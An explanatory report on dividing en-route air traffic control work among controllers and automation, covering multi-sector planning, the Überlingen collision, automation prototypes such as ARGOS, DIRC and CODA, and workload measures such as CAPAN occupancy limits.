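The tool's interface was dated. It had its own screen, so a data controller had to look away from the radar to use it. Its list marked a flight in red without naming the other aircraft in the conflict, and the tool could not send proposals to other sectors. The comparison with paper also mixes two changes, removing the strips and adding conflict prediction. A modern display that marks conflicts on the radar picture should draw controllers' eyes away from it less. That may not solve the problem, since the EUROCONTROL demonstrator did this and Dehn and colleagues still expected planning controllers to scan the radar picture less.

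### Who gets the tool

Which controller has the tool determines where a conflict can be overlooked. Suppose two flights, LMN21 and PQR48, are both cruising at 450 knots at flight level 350. At 10:00 the tool predicts that they will cross at 10:12, 7.5 nautical miles inside the sector. PQR48 is already in the sector and talking to its executive controller. LMN21 is in the next sector to the west. It will switch to the executive controller's frequency at 10:09 and cross the boundary at 10:11, so the executive controller has twelve minutes to move PQR48 but only three to move LMN21.

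If only the planning controller has the tool, only he or she knows about the conflict at 10:00 and is responsible for resolving it. The simplest solution is to telephone the western sector and ask for LMN21 to enter at 330. If that sector agrees, the executive controller has nothing to solve. This arrangement lets the executive controller keep watching the radar and makes it clear who acts first.

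The weak point comes when the planning controller leaves a conflict to the executive controller. Participants in the EUROCONTROL study said they would pass on conflicts with an obvious solution, such as those between crossing aircraft. One pair said they would need to talk when passing on a conflict, while the other said they would rarely do so. The demonstrator had a function for flagging a conflict, but the planning controllers seldom used it.

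A planning controller could therefore believe the conflict between LMN21 and PQR48 had been passed on while the executive controller, busy on the radio, knew nothing about it. If the executive controller noticed the conflict only when LMN21 called at 10:09, one of the aircraft would have to turn by about 13 degrees at once to move 5 nautical miles sideways. That is possible, but it leaves little room for a missed call or a slow turn. Pilots repeat clearances back to the controller to prevent this kind of misunderstanding, and executive controllers could likewise repeat back the conflicts they accept.

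Both controllers use France's ERATO (En-Route Air Traffic Organizer). When one selects a flight, the software highlights others that could interfere with it. The controllers also share a list of problems to solve, arranged by time. With a shared tool, both would know about the conflict between LMN21 and PQR48 from 10:00, and the executive controller could move PQR48 at a convenient moment. The planning controller would have less to explain when passing the conflict on.

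In the EUROCONTROL study, the display helped executive controllers in a different way from planning controllers. Executive controllers still found conflicts mainly by scanning the radar, and used the display to remember them and decide which to solve first. A red dot on the aircraft's label gave them a last chance to act if they had misjudged the time. Planning controllers could also count the conflicts on the display to judge whether the executive controller needed help.

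When the two controllers share a tool, each may leave the conflict between LMN21 and PQR48 to the other, or both may try to resolve it. For example, the planning controller may arrange for LMN21 to enter at 330 while the executive controller clears PQR48 down to 330, which puts the aircraft in conflict again at the new level. The tool will show this only after both controllers have entered their changes. A shared display therefore needs to show who has taken each conflict. With that addition, it looks like the safer choice for a centre that can staff both positions, because if one controller misses something, the other still has the information.

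### One planning controller for two executive controllers

Two sectors normally need four controllers, but only three if they share a planning controller. European planners call this person a multi-sector planner. eATM Portal's *Multi-Sector Planning En-route* describes the arrangement as one planning controller organising traffic for two executive controllers, each with their own sector. Flights that pass between the two sectors no longer need an agreement between two planning controllers. The shared planning controller can also choose solutions that suit both sectors and avoid giving more work to the busier executive controller.

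Suppose one planning controller covers both the western sector and the sector where LMN21 and PQR48 will meet. At 10:00 the conflict appears on a list that is longer because it covers both sectors. The planning controller can decide without telephoning a colleague that LMN21 should enter at 330. But LMN21 is still on the western executive controller's frequency, so that controller has to give the clearance. If he or she is busy and overlooks the request, LMN21 stays at 350. By then the planning controller may be working on something else, and the second sector's executive controller has no colleague alongside to notice that LMN21 has not descended.

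Dehn and colleagues assumed that a shared planning controller would have no time to help either executive controller watch the radar or solve conflicts. They argued that conflict detection and monitoring aids could make up for the lost help in some airspace. Their argument is only partly convincing, because the monitoring aids missed changes in climb rate and all the tools depend on executive controllers entering their clearances. Executive controllers also have fewer solutions to choose from, because they will avoid any that need long discussion with the planning controller.

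In a simulation that the German provider DFS ran in March 2006, planning controllers shared between sectors were less likely to keep scanning the radar for conflicts than those with one sector. They made about as many spoken agreements with other controllers, although Dehn and colleagues had expected them to make more. The saving on telephone calls may therefore be real, but the executive controllers lose a second person checking for conflicts.

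NATS tested the arrangement for London's en-route airspace. According to SESAR JU, the partnership that runs Europe's SESAR programme, eight NATS controllers took part in a 12-day exercise. The project's *Final Project Report* describes it as a full-scale simulation of several groups of London sectors, each with one planning controller and two executive controllers. The controllers used the iFACTS tools already in service at the centre, along with new planning tools. Because the exercise tested the staffing and the new tools together, a centre without similar tools could not assume that the staffing would work. An exercise of this size can show whether the job is manageable, but it is unlikely to reveal a mistake that happens once in several thousand flights.

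A later project went further and assigned one planning controller to several executive controllers. SESAR JU's *Final Project Report* (2015) describes the work as the first real-time simulation of this arrangement with software support. Controllers thought that aircraft would need fewer clearances to reach the sector exit and that centres could save on staff. The project collected only opinions and observations, so it did not measure how much workload rose or how many conflicts the team missed.

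In a newer version of the role, the planning controller can move the boundary between sectors to even out the work. SESAR JU's *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing* describes this planning controller as responsible for up to two executive controllers. In the example, moving the boundary west would put LMN21 and PQR48 with the same executive controller several minutes earlier, which would remove the three-minute limit. It would also add LMN21, and any other aircraft in that strip of airspace, to that controller's workload.

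Few countries had adopted shared planning by 2022. The *ATM Master Plan Level 3 Implementation Report 2022* (2022) recorded no progress in two years. Ireland, the only country to have begun, was halfway through implementation, and six others had plans. The arrangement is optional, so slow adoption does not mean centres found it unsafe. But a centre that wants to use it has little operational experience elsewhere to draw on.

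### Planning before the traffic reaches the sector

Another option is to keep both controllers in the sector and add a planning role between the traffic manager and the sector's planning controller. A centre may learn that a sector is about to overload when it is too late to hold flights on the ground but early enough to change the route or level of one or two in the air.

France uses a system called basic extended ATC planning. SESAR JU says it links the position that balances local demand and capacity to the controllers' screens, with procedures for acting on the information displayed. The French safety authority approved it in December 2016 after trials in 2015 and 2016, and the centres at Reims, Bordeaux and Brest now use it.

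An extended planner might notice that the sector will receive too many climbing and crossing flights between 10:05 and 10:20, and ask an earlier sector to keep two of them lower. The planning and executive controllers would then have fewer conflicts to solve and more time for each. The extended planner would not normally deal with LMN21 and PQR48 as a pair.

The added role creates one more handover. A sector's planning controller who does not know why a flight is arriving at an unusual level may offer it a climb and bring back the overload. The request therefore needs to include its purpose and expiry time. SESAR JU lists fewer delays and flow restrictions among the benefits, but it promises improved safety in one place and only unchanged safety in another. The claim of unchanged safety is easier to accept until a centre can show fewer losses of separation.

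Extended planning also does little for a centre that is short of controllers, because someone has to staff the new position. Its advantage over shared planning is that it reduces the sector's work without taking away the planning controller who helps with that work.

### One person doing both jobs

In quiet periods, one controller may do both jobs. This halves the staff for the sector and removes the handover between the two controllers. At 10:00, the same person knows about LMN21 and PQR48, is responsible for the conflict and can act on it.

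The controller can still lose track of the conflict, because the most immediate work usually comes first. A pilot's call needs an immediate answer, so the controller may put off a conflict that is twelve minutes away. After several such calls, it may be only four minutes away. Telephoning the western sector also takes the controller's attention off the radio, so electronic coordination is especially useful here.

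Dehn and colleagues doubted that one person could plan as far ahead as a separate planning controller, and pointed out that a lone controller would have no help with monitoring. Their participants had never worked alone with the tools, so they based this part of their analysis on earlier literature. They expected the tools to help a lone controller at least as much as a pair, but a lone controller also depends on them more.

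The collision over Überlingen, in southern Germany, shows what a second controller can catch. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757 collided, killing all 71 people on board. According to the official investigation, published in 2004 by Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation, two controllers were on the night shift at the Zurich control centre, but one had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years. The other controller did both jobs and also had to guide a late arrival into Friedrichshafen from a second workstation, on a different radio frequency.

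The Tupolev and the Boeing were both at flight level 360 and on the same frequency for about five minutes before they collided. The controller told the Tupolev to descend 43 seconds before the collision, too late to ensure separation. The onboard collision-avoidance equipment then instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller's instruction, so both aircraft descended. The investigators listed the Tupolev crew's decision to keep descending and the controller's late detection of the conflict among the immediate causes.

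A second controller of ordinary skill could have noticed two aircraft converging at the same level. Checking each aircraft once a minute would have given that controller about five chances to do so. The second controller could also have handled the Friedrichshafen arrival, which kept the first controller away from the main radar screen.

Maintenance work that night had also taken the visual short-term conflict alert and the main telephone system out of service. A controller in Karlsruhe got an alert about two minutes before the collision and tried to warn Zurich, but could not get through. An audible alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody there heard it.

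The Überlingen collision shows that a centre can lose its software and its second controller at the same time, when it most needs one to make up for the other. It does not prove that one controller with working tools and a single frequency is unsafe. A centre that lets one person do both jobs because the tools are good therefore needs a rule for when the tools are unavailable. The second controller has to return before maintenance begins and, at other times, stay close enough to take over part of the work within a few minutes of an unexpected failure.

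## Dividing the work between the controllers and the machine

The tools described so far leave the decision and the radio call to a person. Once software can also choose a clearance and send it to the aircraft, a centre has to decide how much of the work to hand over. It can divide the work by function, so that the machine does one stage of the job, such as finding conflicts, for every flight. Or it can divide the work by flight, so that the machine fully controls some aircraft and the controller handles the rest.

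### Sharing by function

Centres with medium-term conflict detection already share work by function. They can extend the machine's role in stages, first letting it recommend solutions and later letting it send them, and can test each stage before adding the next. The controllers remain involved with every aircraft.

Controllers seem willing to let the machine do some of their work. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, asked six controllers at EUROCONTROL's Maastricht centre which tasks they would share or hand over. The controllers would let the machine transfer flights to the next sector, provided they could reject a transfer, and would share routine work and longer-term planning. They wanted to keep short-term tactical decisions for themselves.

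The benefit shrinks if the controller has to check everything the machine proposes. Suppose a controller takes 30 seconds to solve a conflict alone and 20 seconds to check a proposed solution. If the controller rejects one proposal in three and solves those conflicts alone, checking takes 20 seconds per conflict and the rejections add an average of 10, so the tool saves no time. De Rooij and colleagues compare such a machine to a trainee whom an experienced controller has to supervise closely.

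A centre can avoid the checking by letting the machine act without approval. NASA's Ames Research Center tried this in a series of simulations that Prevot and colleagues reviewed in 2012. Software on the ground looked for conflicts and sent routine solutions straight to the aircraft by data link, which carries text messages between the ground and the cockpit. Controllers supervised the software and handled the conflicts it could not resolve. Some runs had two or three times the normal traffic, more than controllers could have separated by hand.

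These simulations remain a useful benchmark for how much capacity automation might add, but the extra traffic also limits what the controller can check. With 48 aircraft, three times as many as in the busier Budapest runs, a single scan would take 48 to 96 seconds. A controller can then work on the problems the software reports but cannot reliably find the ones it misses.

### Sharing by flight

If the machine has full control of some flights, nobody needs to approve its clearances one by one. Controllers stay in practice because they still find conflicts, solve them and instruct pilots, but for fewer aircraft. The machine can start with a narrow range of easy flights and take on harder ones as it improves, much as driverless taxis began in limited parts of a few cities.

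Dividing aircraft between the controller and the machine is difficult because they all share the same airspace. If the machine controls twelve of twenty aircraft and the controller eight, the machine controls both aircraft in 66 of the 190 pairs and the controller controls both in 28. The remaining 96 pairs, about half of the total, have one aircraft under each. Most of these pairs will never come close, but when one does, in what researchers call a mixed conflict, it must be clear whether the controller or the machine should act.

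Suppose the machine controls LMN21 and the executive controller has PQR48, the two flights from the earlier example that are due to cross at flight level 350. *Towards Human-Automation Teamwork in Shared En-Route Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, Tisza and colleagues, 2022) describes three ways to settle the conflict. In the simplest, the controller either solves it or hands PQR48 to the machine so that the machine can solve it. This protects the controller's plan, which the machine does not know, but the controller has to notice the conflict and may have paid little attention to LMN21.

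The machine could also propose a solution, then either wait for the controller to accept it or carry it out unless the controller objects within a set time. De Rooij and colleagues would always require acceptance for a change to PQR48, because that flight is assigned to the controller.

The machine could also steer LMN21 around PQR48. This takes the least human effort, but moving PQR48 might use less time or fuel. The machine and the controller might also both choose 330 for their own aircraft. Two controllers can make the same mistake, but they sit side by side and can quickly resolve it by talking.

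A centre can reduce the number of mixed conflicts by assigning both flights in a likely conflict to the controllers, or both to the machine. To do this, it needs a good way to choose which flights the machine handles.

### Which flights are simple enough

The Maastricht centre's idea is to give the machine "basic" flights, which need little monitoring or thought. In the 1990s, researchers proposed setting aside flights with no problems, but this saved little work because controllers hardly look at such flights anyway. De Rooij and colleagues concluded that the machine must also take some flights that need instructions. But these flights tend to climb or descend, which makes them more likely to meet other flights.

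A simple rule is to classify an aircraft as basic if it enters and leaves the sector at the same flight level, such as 350, and as non-basic if it changes level, for example by climbing from 290 to 370. This rule is easy to explain, but it misses some cases. One Maastricht controller kept a slow Beluga cargo aircraft under manual control although it never changed level, because it was flying just above airspace that another centre controls and traffic from below might have affected it.

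In *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control*, De Rooij (2025) added one flight at a time to recorded traffic pictures and asked Maastricht controllers how complex it was. The controllers agreed well about the easiest and the hardest flights, and their ratings depended mostly on whether the flight might interact with others. A centre could therefore use one rule to allocate flights for all its controllers, at least in the clear cases, but the rule has to consider the surrounding traffic. It also has to allow for change, because a climbing flight may become simple once it has levelled off clear of the others, and a storm may make a level flight complex by pushing other aircraft into its path.

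### Six controllers and a digital colleague

The six Maastricht controllers, who had about 15 years' experience on average, also tried sharing by flight in a simulation. Each worked alone for an hour and a half in two combined sectors over the Netherlands and Germany, with 15 to 30 aircraft at once. Controllers today would handle 20 to 25 in an area of that size.

For each arriving flight, the controller chose whether to keep it or assign it to the machine, and could change this at any time. The machine kept its own flights apart by changing their levels, and brought them to the right level for the next sector. It could not turn an aircraft or shorten its route. It left any conflict between one of its flights and one of the controller's to the controller. It displayed the clearances it had given but not the ones it planned to give next.

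Coloured labels suggested who should take each flight. The rule behind the suggestions was different for each controller, and none of the controllers knew what their rule was.

| Controller | Flights suggested for the machine | Flight time the controller gave to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Those changing level by more than 2,000 feet | 77% |
| 2 | Those changing level by 2,000 feet or less | 85% |
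| 3 | Those entering through the eastern sector | 60% |
| 4 | Those entering through the western sector | 88% |
| 5 | None | 80% |
| 6 | All | 77% |

The suggestions made little difference. Controller 5, whose labels suggested keeping everything, gave away slightly more than controller 6, whose labels suggested keeping nothing. Only controller 3 made a real effort to follow them. Three of the six controllers rejected the idea of dividing the work by sector because they thought the choice should depend on the traffic.

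So controllers were willing to hand over many flights. Their trust in the machine was low after ten minutes of training but had largely recovered by the end, and most found it somewhat useful. But they were working under easy conditions. The simulation had no wind or radio calls, and the pilots carried out every clearance immediately.

The controllers were in control for only 23% of the flight time but gave 51% of the clearances. In 116 cases they controlled a flight for a minute or less, often to give it a shorter route before passing it to the machine. These brief handovers resemble the back-and-forth that dividing the work by flight is supposed to avoid. De Rooij and colleagues attribute them partly to the machine's limited abilities. The controllers said they would have delegated more if the machine could give direct routes.

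The controllers' ratings of workload in the simulation did not fall as the machine's share of the work rose, so a centre cannot use these results to justify giving each controller more aircraft. The machine may still save some work, but the simulation could not rule this in or out because the traffic was light and nobody did a run without the machine.

All six controllers said they paid less attention to the machine's flights, which appeared in blue, although they knew they were still responsible for them. One was surprised by a short-term conflict alert between one of his aircraft and one of the machine's. He had missed the second aircraft in what he called "a sea of blue aircraft".

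The controllers complained most about not knowing what the machine would do, especially where an aircraft would begin to climb or descend. Some took back control of a flight shortly before its descent to avoid a surprise. Controller 4, who had handed over nearly everything, began redirecting flights by hand after about an hour. The controller described this as testing the automation, but de Rooij and colleagues suspected boredom. Only one of the six controllers thought of the arrangement as teamwork.

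De Rooij later repeated the experiment with a more capable machine that gave the controllers more information. He compared a simple rule, which allocated flights by traffic stream, with one based on how flights would interact. Controllers preferred the second, which was also slightly more efficient. They still needed the machine to be able to give all the instructions they could, and to take account of standing agreements with neighbouring sectors. Without those agreements, a machine may deliver a flight to a safe level that controllers in the next sector do not expect.

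### ARGOS at Maastricht

The Maastricht centre's ARGOS prototype combines both ways of sharing the work. According to EUROCONTROL, it should show the controller which solutions are free of conflicts, recommend the best one, and carry out solutions by itself under certain conditions, such as night traffic. The centre also plans to let it control basic flights while controllers handle the others.

The centre could use the time saved to run larger or busier sectors with the same staff. De Rooij and colleagues suggest that one controller and a computer could eventually replace today's pair of controllers. Each change would leave less spare human attention to catch the machine's mistakes.

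Night traffic is a sensible place to start because fewer aircraft mean fewer mixed conflicts. But centres also have the fewest people on duty at night, as Zurich did during the Überlingen collision. If ARGOS failed, a controller who has had little to do for an hour could have to take over several flights at once. The centre would need to decide in advance how many flights that controller could handle, and limit what it gives ARGOS accordingly.

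ARGOS is still in development. De Rooij described it that way in May 2025, and Carvell and colleagues called it a prototype in January 2026.

### Teaching the machine how controllers route traffic

A machine that controls its own flights will cause fewer surprises if it handles them as the controller would. The German Aerospace Center (DLR) is developing a digital controller for this purpose. Like the Delft team, DLR assigns whole flights to the human or the machine. *Synergies in the Skies* (2025) describes how the digital controller could form a picture of the traffic similar to the human's.

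The software finds the points where recorded flight paths cross, groups nearby points and links them. This produces a map of the routes that controllers actually use, which may differ from the published ones because controllers often give direct routes. The DLR team treat this map as an approximation of the controller's mental picture.

The software then measures the current traffic in several ways:

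- **Closeness to habit** is the average distance between a flight's path and the nearest routes on the map. A low figure means that the flight is going where controllers usually send such flights.
- **Complexity** depends on how flights meet. Two flights that approach the same point from crossing directions within five minutes of each other get the highest weight, 10. Two that fly in nearly the same direction get the lowest, 1.
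- **Conflict risk** comes from how close flights will pass when they are legally separated but nearer than a controller would like.
- **Density** shows which parts of the sector are crowded and where there is room to move an aircraft.

The team worked through one example using six hours of recorded traffic from May 2017 in a sector near Celle in northern Germany. The real controllers had already solved the conflicts in the recording, so the team created new ones by changing one flight's level. The software had to keep two flights, RYR2MM and WZZ601, away from a third. For each of the two, it generated a short path, one close to the original and one along the usual routes.

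It chose the usual routes for RYR2MM, which kept the aircraft further apart but meant a longer detour. For WZZ601, which had less room to move, it chose the path close to the original. This caused less interaction with other traffic but brought the aircraft nearer to the 7-nautical-mile minimum the team had set.

These choices look reasonable, but no controller took part in the example. It shows that software can measure how closely a path resembles past habits, but it does not show that a human and a machine understand the traffic in the same way. A controller may be planning to climb PQR48 in two minutes for a reason that cannot be found in past flights. The human also has to understand the machine, and these measures do not test that. *Collaborative Air Traffic Control* (Gerdes, Wüstenbecker and colleagues, 2025) describes the next step, a workshop with eight controllers on how the digital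 controller resolves conflicts.

The design also affects who decides. The software displays possible paths on the controller's screen, and the controller can choose one. If the controller does not choose, the software selects a path and applies it. A controller who is too busy to choose therefore leaves the decision to the software.

DLR has since run simulations with human controllers and the digital controller, DIRC. DLR's *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit* (2026) reports that the teams handled up to 25% more traffic than the sector's stated maximum. DLR's *AI-Driven Automation and Flexibility for Air Traffic Control* describes this as safe and efficient, and says DIRC should allow one controller to run a sector.

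The 25% figure is hard to interpret because the 2026 announcement does not report how many controllers took part, how long they sustained that level of traffic, or how two controllers would have handled it without DIRC. A sector's stated maximum normally includes a margin, so an ordinary pair might also exceed it for a while. Before using the figure to reduce staff, a centre would need to compare one controller using DIRC with the usual pair, including in runs where DIRC fails.

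### CODA's rules for handing over a task

CODA, a European research project, gives the machine much less. Its assistant takes over small supporting tasks, while the controller keeps every decision about separation. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, allow a task to pass to the machine only if it meets all of these conditions:

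- It does not create, change or replace a clearance that keeps aircraft apart or is otherwise critical to safety.
- It has no direct and immediate effect on separation.
- Its duration and its consequences are limited.
- The controller can see it, interrupt it, reverse it and recover from it.
- Nothing in the traffic, the radio calls or the coordination with other sectors makes it unclear who should act.

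The machine would normally be allowed to change the code that identifies an aircraft on radar. It may also handle a direct route that only shortens a flight and causes no conflict, but not one that the controller needs to avoid another aircraft. It may not take any task for a flight in a known or suspected conflict.

These rules depend on reasons that may not be available to the software. A controller might delay a routine instruction on purpose, to keep an option open or because the pilot has not yet confirmed the last one. The software would register only an unfinished task. Veyrié and colleagues accept this limitation and expect the controller to refuse or take back the task in such cases.

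CODA has three modes. In Manual, it only monitors and informs the controller. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it announces that it is taking a task and goes ahead unless the controller objects.

To choose the mode, CODA rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3), both now and for the near future. A high rating for mental state means that the controller needs more support. The ratings combine in a weighted average:

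score = current weight × current rating + future weight × predicted rating

The two weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the score is 2.5 when traffic is medium now and about to become high. CODA takes the highest of the three scores and moves to a more active mode if that score stays above a threshold for long enough. The threshold for moving back is lower, which stops the mode from switching back and forth.

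CODA may enter Proactive-Strong only when it has a reliable estimate of the controller's mental state from body sensors and behaviour. The rules are inconsistent about what happens when it loses that estimate. One passage allows Proactive-Light without it, but the rules for changing modes send CODA from Proactive-Light back to Manual. If a sensor failed during a rush, switching to Manual would return tasks to an already busy controller. Staying in Proactive-Light would be safer, since the controller could still turn down any offer.

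The controller can take tasks back in every mode. In an early version of Proactive-Strong, controllers had five seconds to object. Controllers in a workshop said this was much too short and that ten seconds would be better, and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take back a task at any time before the machine started it. Veyrié and colleagues adopted both points as requirements, along with several minutes' warning before a change of mode.

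The rules come from three workshops with a total of eight experienced controllers, and only two attended the one that discussed the five seconds. Feedback from so few people is enough to reveal a bad design choice, but it does not show that fifteen seconds is enough or that the assistant reduces workload.

### Who is in charge in each arrangement

Every project described here says that a human remains in charge. The table shows what that human would do under each arrangement if a centre used it for clearances that keep aircraft apart.

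| Arrangement | Detects | Decides | Transmits | Monitors | Answers for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine informs | Machine and controllers | Controllers | Executive controller | Controllers, with monitoring aids | Controllers |
| Machine recommends | Machine and controllers | Controller, who accepts, changes or rejects the advice | Executive controller, or machine after approval | Controllers, with monitoring aids | Controllers |
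| Machine acts unless stopped | Mainly machine | Machine, unless the controller objects in time | Machine | Machine, with the controller as a backup | Controllers |
| Machine controls assigned flights | Machine for its own flights; controller for mixed conflicts in the Delft simulation | Machine for its own flights | Machine for its own flights | Machine, with the controller as a backup | Controllers, including for the machine's flights |

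Lower rows of the table give the machine more of the work, but the last column stays the same. In the Delft team's plan, the controller is ultimately responsible for every flight in the sector, including those the machine directs.

**When the machine informs**, the controller has to notice conflicts it misses and recognise false alerts. The controller is clearly in charge and can change anything, because no aircraft manoeuvres until somebody speaks to the pilot. However, the display influences where the controller looks.

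When the machine recommends a solution, the controller has to notice any faults in it, even if it looks good. If the machine advises descending LMN21 to flight level 330, the controller must know whether another aircraft needs that level. The controller can reject or change the advice, and is in charge as long as there is time to check it. A centre can test whether controllers are checking by recording how long they take to accept advice and how often they reject bad advice that trainers plant in a simulation. If they accept complicated solutions within two seconds, they are probably approving them without reading them.

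**When the machine acts unless stopped**, the controller also has to notice the proposal in time. A controller who looks at each aircraft once a minute has about an 8% chance of looking at the right one during a five-second window, and a 25% chance during a fifteen-second window. A clear notification improves these odds, but less if the controller is on the telephone or solving another conflict. Once the machine has sent the clearance, the controller can correct it only by issuing another, and the aircraft may already have left its level.

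A right to object therefore gives the controller real control over a change of identification code, which the controller can reverse later, but only weak control over a turn or a descent. If a centre wants the controller to decide on turns and descents, the machine should not act on them without the controller's approval.

When the machine controls the flights assigned to it, the controller has to notice trouble among aircraft that he or she has deliberately stopped watching. The controller can take back any of them, but first has to work out what the machine was doing and why. The controller is fully in charge of the remaining flights and of the choice to delegate, but control over the delegated flights is mostly nominal, as the conflict in the "sea of blue aircraft" suggests.

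The centre could make the controller watch the delegated flights as closely as the others, but that would undo most of the reduction in workload. It would be more honest for the organisation that runs the centre to take responsibility for what the machine does with its flights, and to show that the machine can keep them apart without human help. Controllers would be responsible for their own flights and for mixed conflicts, which the software would have to flag early enough for one person to solve.

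## Estimating and measuring workload

Controllers who are expected to check a tool's advice need time to do so. A centre can estimate that time before anyone tries the tool by adding up the time tasks take in a busy hour, with and without the tool, and comparing the totals. The totals don't measure how much effort the work takes, so a trial with real controllers has to measure that.

### Adding up the tasks

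The estimate multiplies the number of times each task occurs by its duration, adds the results, and divides by the time available:

occupancy = total seconds of work ÷ seconds available

Occupancy here means the share of a controller's time spent on tasks. Traffic managers also use the word for the number of aircraft in a sector at one time.

Suppose forty flights pass through a sector in an hour. The executive controller spends 45 seconds on each flight and another 60 seconds on each of ten conflicts. The flights take 30 minutes and the conflicts 10, so occupancy is 67%. The figures in this example are illustrative, and a centre would have to time its own controllers.

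Now the centre installs a tool that recommends solutions and saves 30 seconds per conflict, or 5 minutes in the hour. The tool also raises 25 alerts that take 15 seconds each to check, which adds 6 minutes 15 seconds, so occupancy rises to 69%. The tool would save the executive controller time only if it raised fewer than 20 alerts or if the controller could check each one in under 12 seconds.

The centre could give the checking to the planning controller instead. The table assumes that the planning controller's other tasks fill 33 minutes.

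| Arrangement | Executive controller | Planning controller | Total work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 40 min (67%) | 33 min (55%) | 73 min |
| Tool, executive controller checks alerts | 41 min 15 s (69%) | 33 min (55%) | 74 min 15 s |
| Tool, planning controller checks alerts | 35 min (58%) | 39 min 15 s (65%) | 74 min 15 s |

The last arrangement may well be worthwhile, because it frees five minutes for the executive controller, who talks to the pilots. But it increases the two controllers' combined work, and a supplier who measured only the executive controller's workload would report a drop of eight percentage points.

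The table also leaves out some work the tool creates. If the planning controller needs 10 seconds to explain each conflict, both controllers each lose 100 seconds, or almost three percentage points. If the executive controller has to enter 80 clearances at 3 seconds each, that takes another 4 minutes, unless he or she types while speaking.

### The 70% limit

EUROCONTROL's CAPAN method does this calculation in software for 24 hours of simulated traffic. According to Russo's *EUROCONTROL NM CAPAN Methodology*, a sector reaches capacity when tasks fill 70% of a controller's hour, or 42 minutes. The other 18 minutes are for recovery and for work the model cannot list as separate events, such as general radar monitoring. CAPAN classes 54% to 69% as heavy load, a range that includes every figure in the table above.

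EUROCONTROL set the 70% limit by adjusting the model during its first studies and comparing it with real-time simulations. The limit has been in use for a long time, and *Pessimistic Sector Capacity Estimation* (Flynn, Benkouar and Christien, 2003) listed the same figure and the same bands below it. If a tool makes controllers do more monitoring, that work takes up part of the 18 minutes, but the calculation leaves it out unless somebody adds it as a task.

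Flynn and colleagues also tested a shorter formula for an hour's work, in seconds:

workload = 43 × flights + 70 × crossing conflicts + 10 × other conflicts + 15 × climbs and descents

For forty flights and ten crossing conflicts, this gives 2,420 seconds, or 67% of the hour, as in the example above. If the traffic also includes twenty climbs or descents, occupancy rises to 76%, which counts as overload.

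A flight count alone is a poor guide to workload. In one sector of the Maastricht centre, Flynn and colleagues found that anything from 29 to 51 flights could produce an occupancy between 50% and 55%. Capacity estimates also depend heavily on the method. For another Maastricht sector, the centre had declared a capacity of 33 flights an hour, while CAPAN gave 42, a curve fitted to CAPAN's data gave 49, and the short formula gave 54. A 10% capacity gain predicted by a tool's supplier would be much smaller than the spread among these figures.

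Other countries set different limits. Brazil and Saudi Arabia use 60%, according to the International Civil Aviation Organization's (ICAO) *Workshop Key Takeaways*. The United States uses 90% of a 15-minute period, according to the FAA's *Models to Determine Airspace Capacity*. Vern Payne, who answered questions about the American method in ICAO's *Airspace Capacity* (2025), attributed the higher limit to automation that relieves controllers of coordination and similar duties.

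The American limit may also be higher because the model counts more of the work. The FAA lists scanning as a task, whereas CAPAN leaves general monitoring in the unused 30%. If a centre adopted the American limit but kept the European task list, its controllers would have only six minutes an hour for general monitoring and any other unlisted work.

All these limits assume an average controller. Payne said that supervisors, who know their staff, adjust for experience on the day. He also said that the 36 seconds per aircraft in an older American formula came from observers with stopwatches who sat behind controllers. An observer can time a radio call, but not the thinking before it. The FAA notes that such simulations calculate taskload rather than workload, because they lack controllers' judgement and experience. Its remedy is to have working controllers correct the model, and CAPAN studies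 involve at least two from each unit.

### Work that moves into short peaks

An hourly average can hide a shorter period of overload. Suppose 15 of the forty flights and 5 of the ten conflicts fall within the same 15 minutes. The executive controller then has 975 seconds of work to do in 900 seconds, an occupancy of 108%. Occupancy over the other 45 minutes averages 53%, so the hourly figure is still 67%, which is within the European limit.

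If 12 of the tool's 25 alerts fall within those 15 minutes and the executive controller checks them, the figure rises to 112%. If the planning controller checks them instead, the figure is 92%, still just above the American limit, and the planning controller gains three minutes of work at the busiest time. A controller with more work than time has to postpone something or do it less thoroughly. Checking the tool's advice is easy to cut short because the aircraft will usually be safe anyway.

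The American method catches such peaks by calculating occupancy for 15-minute windows starting at every minute of the day. Counting the aircraft in the sector at each moment also helps catch them. In *Hourly Entry Count Versus Occupancy Count*, Dalichampt and Plusquellec (2007) worked out how this count relates to the hourly number of flights entering each sector.

To find work that has moved between people, a trial should use the same traffic with and without the tool and record both controllers. If the tool leads them to send more requests to neighbouring sectors or the traffic manager, the trial should count those people's work too. A log of who did each task and when lets researchers compare each person's busiest 15 minutes as well as the averages. The log should also show how long tasks wait, because late replies to pilots and unopened alerts are early signs of a peak that a controller's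 total working time may not reveal.

### What each measure misses

Workload also depends on the person, so a trial has to measure the controllers as well as count their tasks.

| Measure | How it works | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Instantaneous Self-Assessment (ISA) | Controllers rate their workload from 1 to 5 every few minutes | Peaks between prompts, and ratings that busy controllers skip |
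| Air Traffic Workload Input Technique (ATWIT) | The same idea, with 7 or 10 points | The same |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | After a run, controllers rate aspects such as mental demand, time pressure and frustration, giving a score from 0 to 100 | When the work was hard, and for how long |
| Communication time | Analysts add up radio and telephone time from recordings | Thinking, scanning, typing and electronic messages |
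| Eye tracking | Cameras record where controllers look | Whether they understood what they saw |
| Brain and heart recordings | Sensors pick up signals that change with mental effort | Which task caused the effort, and whether it was useful |

Ratings given during the work are simple and reasonably sound. *An experimental evaluation of instantaneous self-assessment as a measure of workload* (1996) compared ISA with other measures during a tracking task. The ISA ratings correlated with ratings given afterwards, changes in heart rhythm, and performance. But answering a prompt is an extra task, which can raise workload or disturb the main task. The number of points on the scale also affects how reliable the ratings are, according to an FAA report on ATWIT. Trials that use different scales are therefore hard to compare.

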